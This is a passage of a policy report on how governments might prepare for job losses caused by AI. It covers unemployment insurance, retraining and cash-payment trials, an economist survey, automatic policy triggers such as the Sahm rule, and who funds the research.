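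Better data and unemployment insurance are the easiest preparations to justify. CQ Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would add questions about AI to federal surveys. Another bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI.

Unemployment insurance needs repair regardless of how AI develops. Bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements since 1980, according to *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* by NELP, a group that campaigns for workers. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) points out that many states run the system on old computers that couldn't handle the number of claims during the pandemic. Some states took months to set up emergency benefits. Only about one in four eligible workers applies, and most of the others wrongly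 think they don't qualify, according to official figures cited by Senator Bennet's office (2024).

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* prefers unemployment insurance to a universal basic income because the system already exists in all 50 states. But Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* objects that it was designed for temporary job loss, not lasting changes in which jobs exist. It also generally excludes people who have never had a job, such as the graduates whom firms have stopped hiring.

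The case for tax reform depends much more on how much work AI takes over. Growiec and colleagues argue that if machines come to do all essential work, the only lasting ways to reduce inequality would be to tax capital, such as computers and robots, or to spread its ownership. If AI remains a tool that people use, workers keep a large share of income and the case for such a big change is much weaker.

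Investment accounts have to start early because they grow slowly. At a 5% annual return, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in 20 years but only $1,160 in three. Anthropic wants every American to have an account eventually, perhaps partly funded with shares in AI companies. It accepts that this wouldn't help people who lose their jobs soon.

Emergency powers could apply to how companies develop AI or to how employers use it. The bills before Congress mostly concern development. Anthropic says it would support rules on how fast firms replace workers if unemployment reached about 10% and the economy couldn't adapt. The rules would have to cover every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. A government could abuse emergency powers, for example by shutting down a political opponent's company, so a law that creates them should include an expiry date and court review.

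### What economists and the public support

Karger and colleagues asked their respondents about six policies. The table shows the median economist's forecast of each policy's effect by 2030 if AI progress were rapid. Effects are in percentage points, and growth figures are annual averages.

| Policy | Effect on growth | Effect on participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Chance of adoption by end of 2026 |
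|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, up to $25,000 a year for two years | +0.2 | +1 | 71.8% | 78.5% | 10% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% | 10% |
| Federal AI development programme, about $120 billion a year | +0.2 | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% | 15% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% | 0.4% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% | 6.6% |
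| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | +2 | 13.7% | 57.1% | 0.8% |

The columns are based on different assumptions. Respondents said whether they supported each policy without assuming rapid progress, so their answers don't show how many economists would back a basic income if machines outperformed people at most work. The estimated chances of adoption were for a period of less than 15 months, but many respondents thought rapid progress would make a basic income or similar policies more likely in the long run.

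Retraining was the economists' favourite policy, but they didn't expect it to solve the problem. Several doubted that people could retrain as fast as machines improved. Under rapid AI progress, the economists expected labour force participation to fall by more than three percentage points by 2030. Karger and colleagues calculate that each point is about 2.8 million people.

The job guarantee would keep twice as many people in the labour force, yet more than half of the economists opposed it. Many doubted that the government could find productive work for everyone who asked. The public was four times as likely as the economists to support it. Both groups' median forecast was a two-point gain in participation, so they disagree more about whether the policy is a good idea than about its effect on participation.

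Growth and labor force participation are also poor tests of policies meant to protect people's incomes. Most economists supported better unemployment benefits even though they expected no effect on either measure. A basic income that led 2% of adults to stop working would hurt the economy if employers needed them, but much less if machines could do their jobs.

### Trials of retraining and cash payments

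Job training, the policy economists favour most, has a mixed record. In a large American trial, the research firm Mathematica compared people offered basic job-search services, people also offered counselling, and people offered both counselling and money for training. Counselling raised earnings modestly, but adding money for training didn't raise them further in the first 30 months.

Training designed with particular employers has done better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that earnings rose by more than 10%, and by over 30% in the best cases. But the programmes screened out many applicants, so a typical laid-off worker might gain less.

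Wage insurance pays people part of the wages they lose when they take a lower-paid job. Karger and colleagues cite an American study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive in which the insurance shortened unemployment by about four months, raised total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself. According to Anthropic, results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

The best-known American trial of cash payments gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others got $50 a month. OpenAI's Sam Altman helped pay for it. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that the larger payments reduced labour force participation by two percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week. Recipients didn't find better jobs, which had been one hope for the policy. The economists forecast the same two-point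 fall for a national basic income, and some may have had this trial in mind. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. They found hardly any more work than other unemployed people but were more satisfied with their lives.

None of these trials took place while many occupations were shrinking at once. If a city has 500 unfilled jobs for electricians, a trial that trains 100 people could place them all, but if 5,000 office workers took the same course, at least 4,500 would have to look elsewhere. Even in the successful trials, some of the gains may have come from trainees taking jobs that other workers would have got. Bruno Crépon and colleagues found that job counselling for young French graduates helped them partly at the expense of other job seekers, especially where jobs were scarce. AI might also become able to do the new work before the trainees have finished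 learning it.

The cash trials have different limits. Recipients knew that the money would stop, so few could safely give up a career. Donors or an existing budget paid for the trials, whereas the basic income in Karger and colleagues' survey came with a 15% sales tax. Most recipients could also still find work if they wanted it, so the trials can't show how people would live on such payments if employers no longer needed them.

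Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) acknowledges that the evidence on retraining may not carry over to AI. It proposes a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand a promising programme to see whether it still worked at scale. The drill would test whether the programme could find enough teachers and employers, but it couldn't reproduce a labour market in which many occupations were shrinking.

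### Policies that start automatically

A legislature can decide in advance that a policy will start when some indicator crosses a threshold. The United States has had such a policy since 1970, when Congress created a programme that extends unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Its triggers can respond late and unevenly, so Congress has also repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

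In February 2026, Senator Brian Schatz was working on an AI bill that would require federal agencies to prioritize jobs in their decisions if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). The same threshold could instead trigger extra benefits.

To see how quickly that would work, suppose unemployment is 4% in December and then rises by half a point a month for 16 months, to 12%. It would end up about as high as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, but get there much faster.

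1. Unemployment averages 5% in the first quarter, 6.5% in the second and 8% in the third. The second quarter above the line therefore ends on 30 September.
2. The government publishes September's figure about a week later.
3. States take eight weeks to adjust their systems and process claims, so the first extra payments arrive in early December.

By then unemployment is about 9.5%, and more than two-thirds of the rise has already happened. An earlier trigger would help much more than faster payment. The economist Claudia Sahm devised a rule that triggers when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low of the past year. In this example, February's figures would trigger it. The table shows how much of the rise has already happened when the first payment arrives.

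| Trigger | States need eight weeks to pay | States need two weeks to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5.5% for two quarters | 69% | 61% |
| Half a point above the past year's low | 26% | 17% |

Without a trigger, if Congress started work in October and took six months to pass a law, the money would arrive about a month after unemployment stopped rising. Congress can move faster, and it passed emergency benefits within weeks in March 2020, but nobody then doubted that a crisis had begun.

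A sensitive trigger will sometimes go off by mistake, as the Sahm rule did in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed. A false alarm costs little for unemployment benefits, because only people without jobs can claim them. Mistakenly starting a basic income for every adult or halting AI development would cost far more, so the triggers for those policies should require stronger evidence.

Unemployment may also be the wrong measure to watch, since AI could reduce hiring or pay first. Anthropic's fund wants to test triggers based on particular industries and occupations. These would respond sooner to a change in one occupation, such as bookkeeping, but they could also lead to narrow rules about who gets help. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises an OpenAI proposal for this and compares the proposal to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct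 American programme with restrictive rules for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Proving that someone lost a job to AI would be even harder than proving they lost it to foreign competition. To avoid this problem, figures for a few occupations could trigger the extra benefits for everyone who is unemployed.

Taxes could have triggers too. Siddarth and Zaremba suggest in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that tax rates could respond to changes in the labour share or to extraordinary profits. A government could then pass a tax on capital now that would stay at zero unless workers' share of income fell a long way. But the labour share is slow to measure and often revised, and companies would have years to move profits abroad before the tax began.

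### Who pays for preparation

Much of the new money comes from AI developers. Anthropic has committed $200 million to outside research on policies for AI's economic effects, mostly in grants of $5 million to $30 million. In a post, Siddarth and Zaremba announce an initial $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which will also pay for measuring and forecasting AI's effects. Google gives selected economists $100,000 each, along with computing and early access to its models, according to Google's *AI and economy researchers*.

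Coefficient Giving has a smaller programme aimed at poorer countries. Mousa (2026) explains in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* that donors to global health have usually assumed that the future will resemble the past. Arizona State University's notice of the call (2026) gives a budget of $10–30 million, and its list of possible topics includes policies to help these countries adapt to job losses. Coefficient Giving also funded Karger and colleagues' survey. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit, works on ways to share AI's gains widely if wages stop providing most people's income.

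The two developers' commitments total at least 15 times Coefficient Giving's budget for this call. Researchers who depend on the developers' money may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the companies, even if nobody asks them to hold back. Independent donors could therefore add most by paying for measurement that developers don't control.

Governments could get earlier notice of falls in hiring by paying for larger surveys. A monthly survey of 500 young people could take six months to detect a 25% fall in hiring, while a survey of 3,000 would take about one month. At an assumed $100 an interview, the extra 2,500 interviews a month would cost $3 million a year and give a labour ministry about five more months' notice. Poorer countries might gain more from this spending, because many have no regular employment survey.

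It would help to assess other developers as METR assessed Anthropic. This should be affordable, since METR needed only a small team, but the developers would have to agree to it or a law would have to require it.

### Waiting or acting early

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may get stuck with policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* identifies the same two risks in the bills on AI and jobs.

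The best reason to wait is that the right policy depends on what kind of change AI brings. Anthropic gives the example of tax credits for firms that keep and retrain their workers. These could save jobs in a temporary slump but can also keep unproductive firms in business. If demand for human work fell permanently, any policy that tied income more closely to having a job could make things worse. Politics may force governments to wait anyway. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), many of OpenAI's proposals, which include a national wealth fund and higher taxes on capital, would become viable only after severe disruption.

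People who favour acting early reply that some preparations don't require a forecast. In *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*, Evermore (2026) argues that policymakers don't need to know the scale or pace of job losses before they act. The argument is convincing for unemployment insurance, Evermore's subject, but less so for a permanent basic income.

Other preparations may be possible only beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have carried far more risk. The essay also argues that agreements to share power have to come before AI starts to speed up research. Countries and companies are more likely to accept them while none knows who will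 come out ahead.

A government can prepare for most of these policies now and decide later whether to use them. It can build and test a payment system, and pass a law that starts a basic income only if a set condition is met. It can also wait to choose which occupations to retrain people for until it knows which ones are growing. But it can't put off trials in the same way, because they take years. A three-year trial of cash payments that begins in 2027 won't finish until 2030, and the economists saw a one-in-seven chance that AI would surpass people at most work by then.
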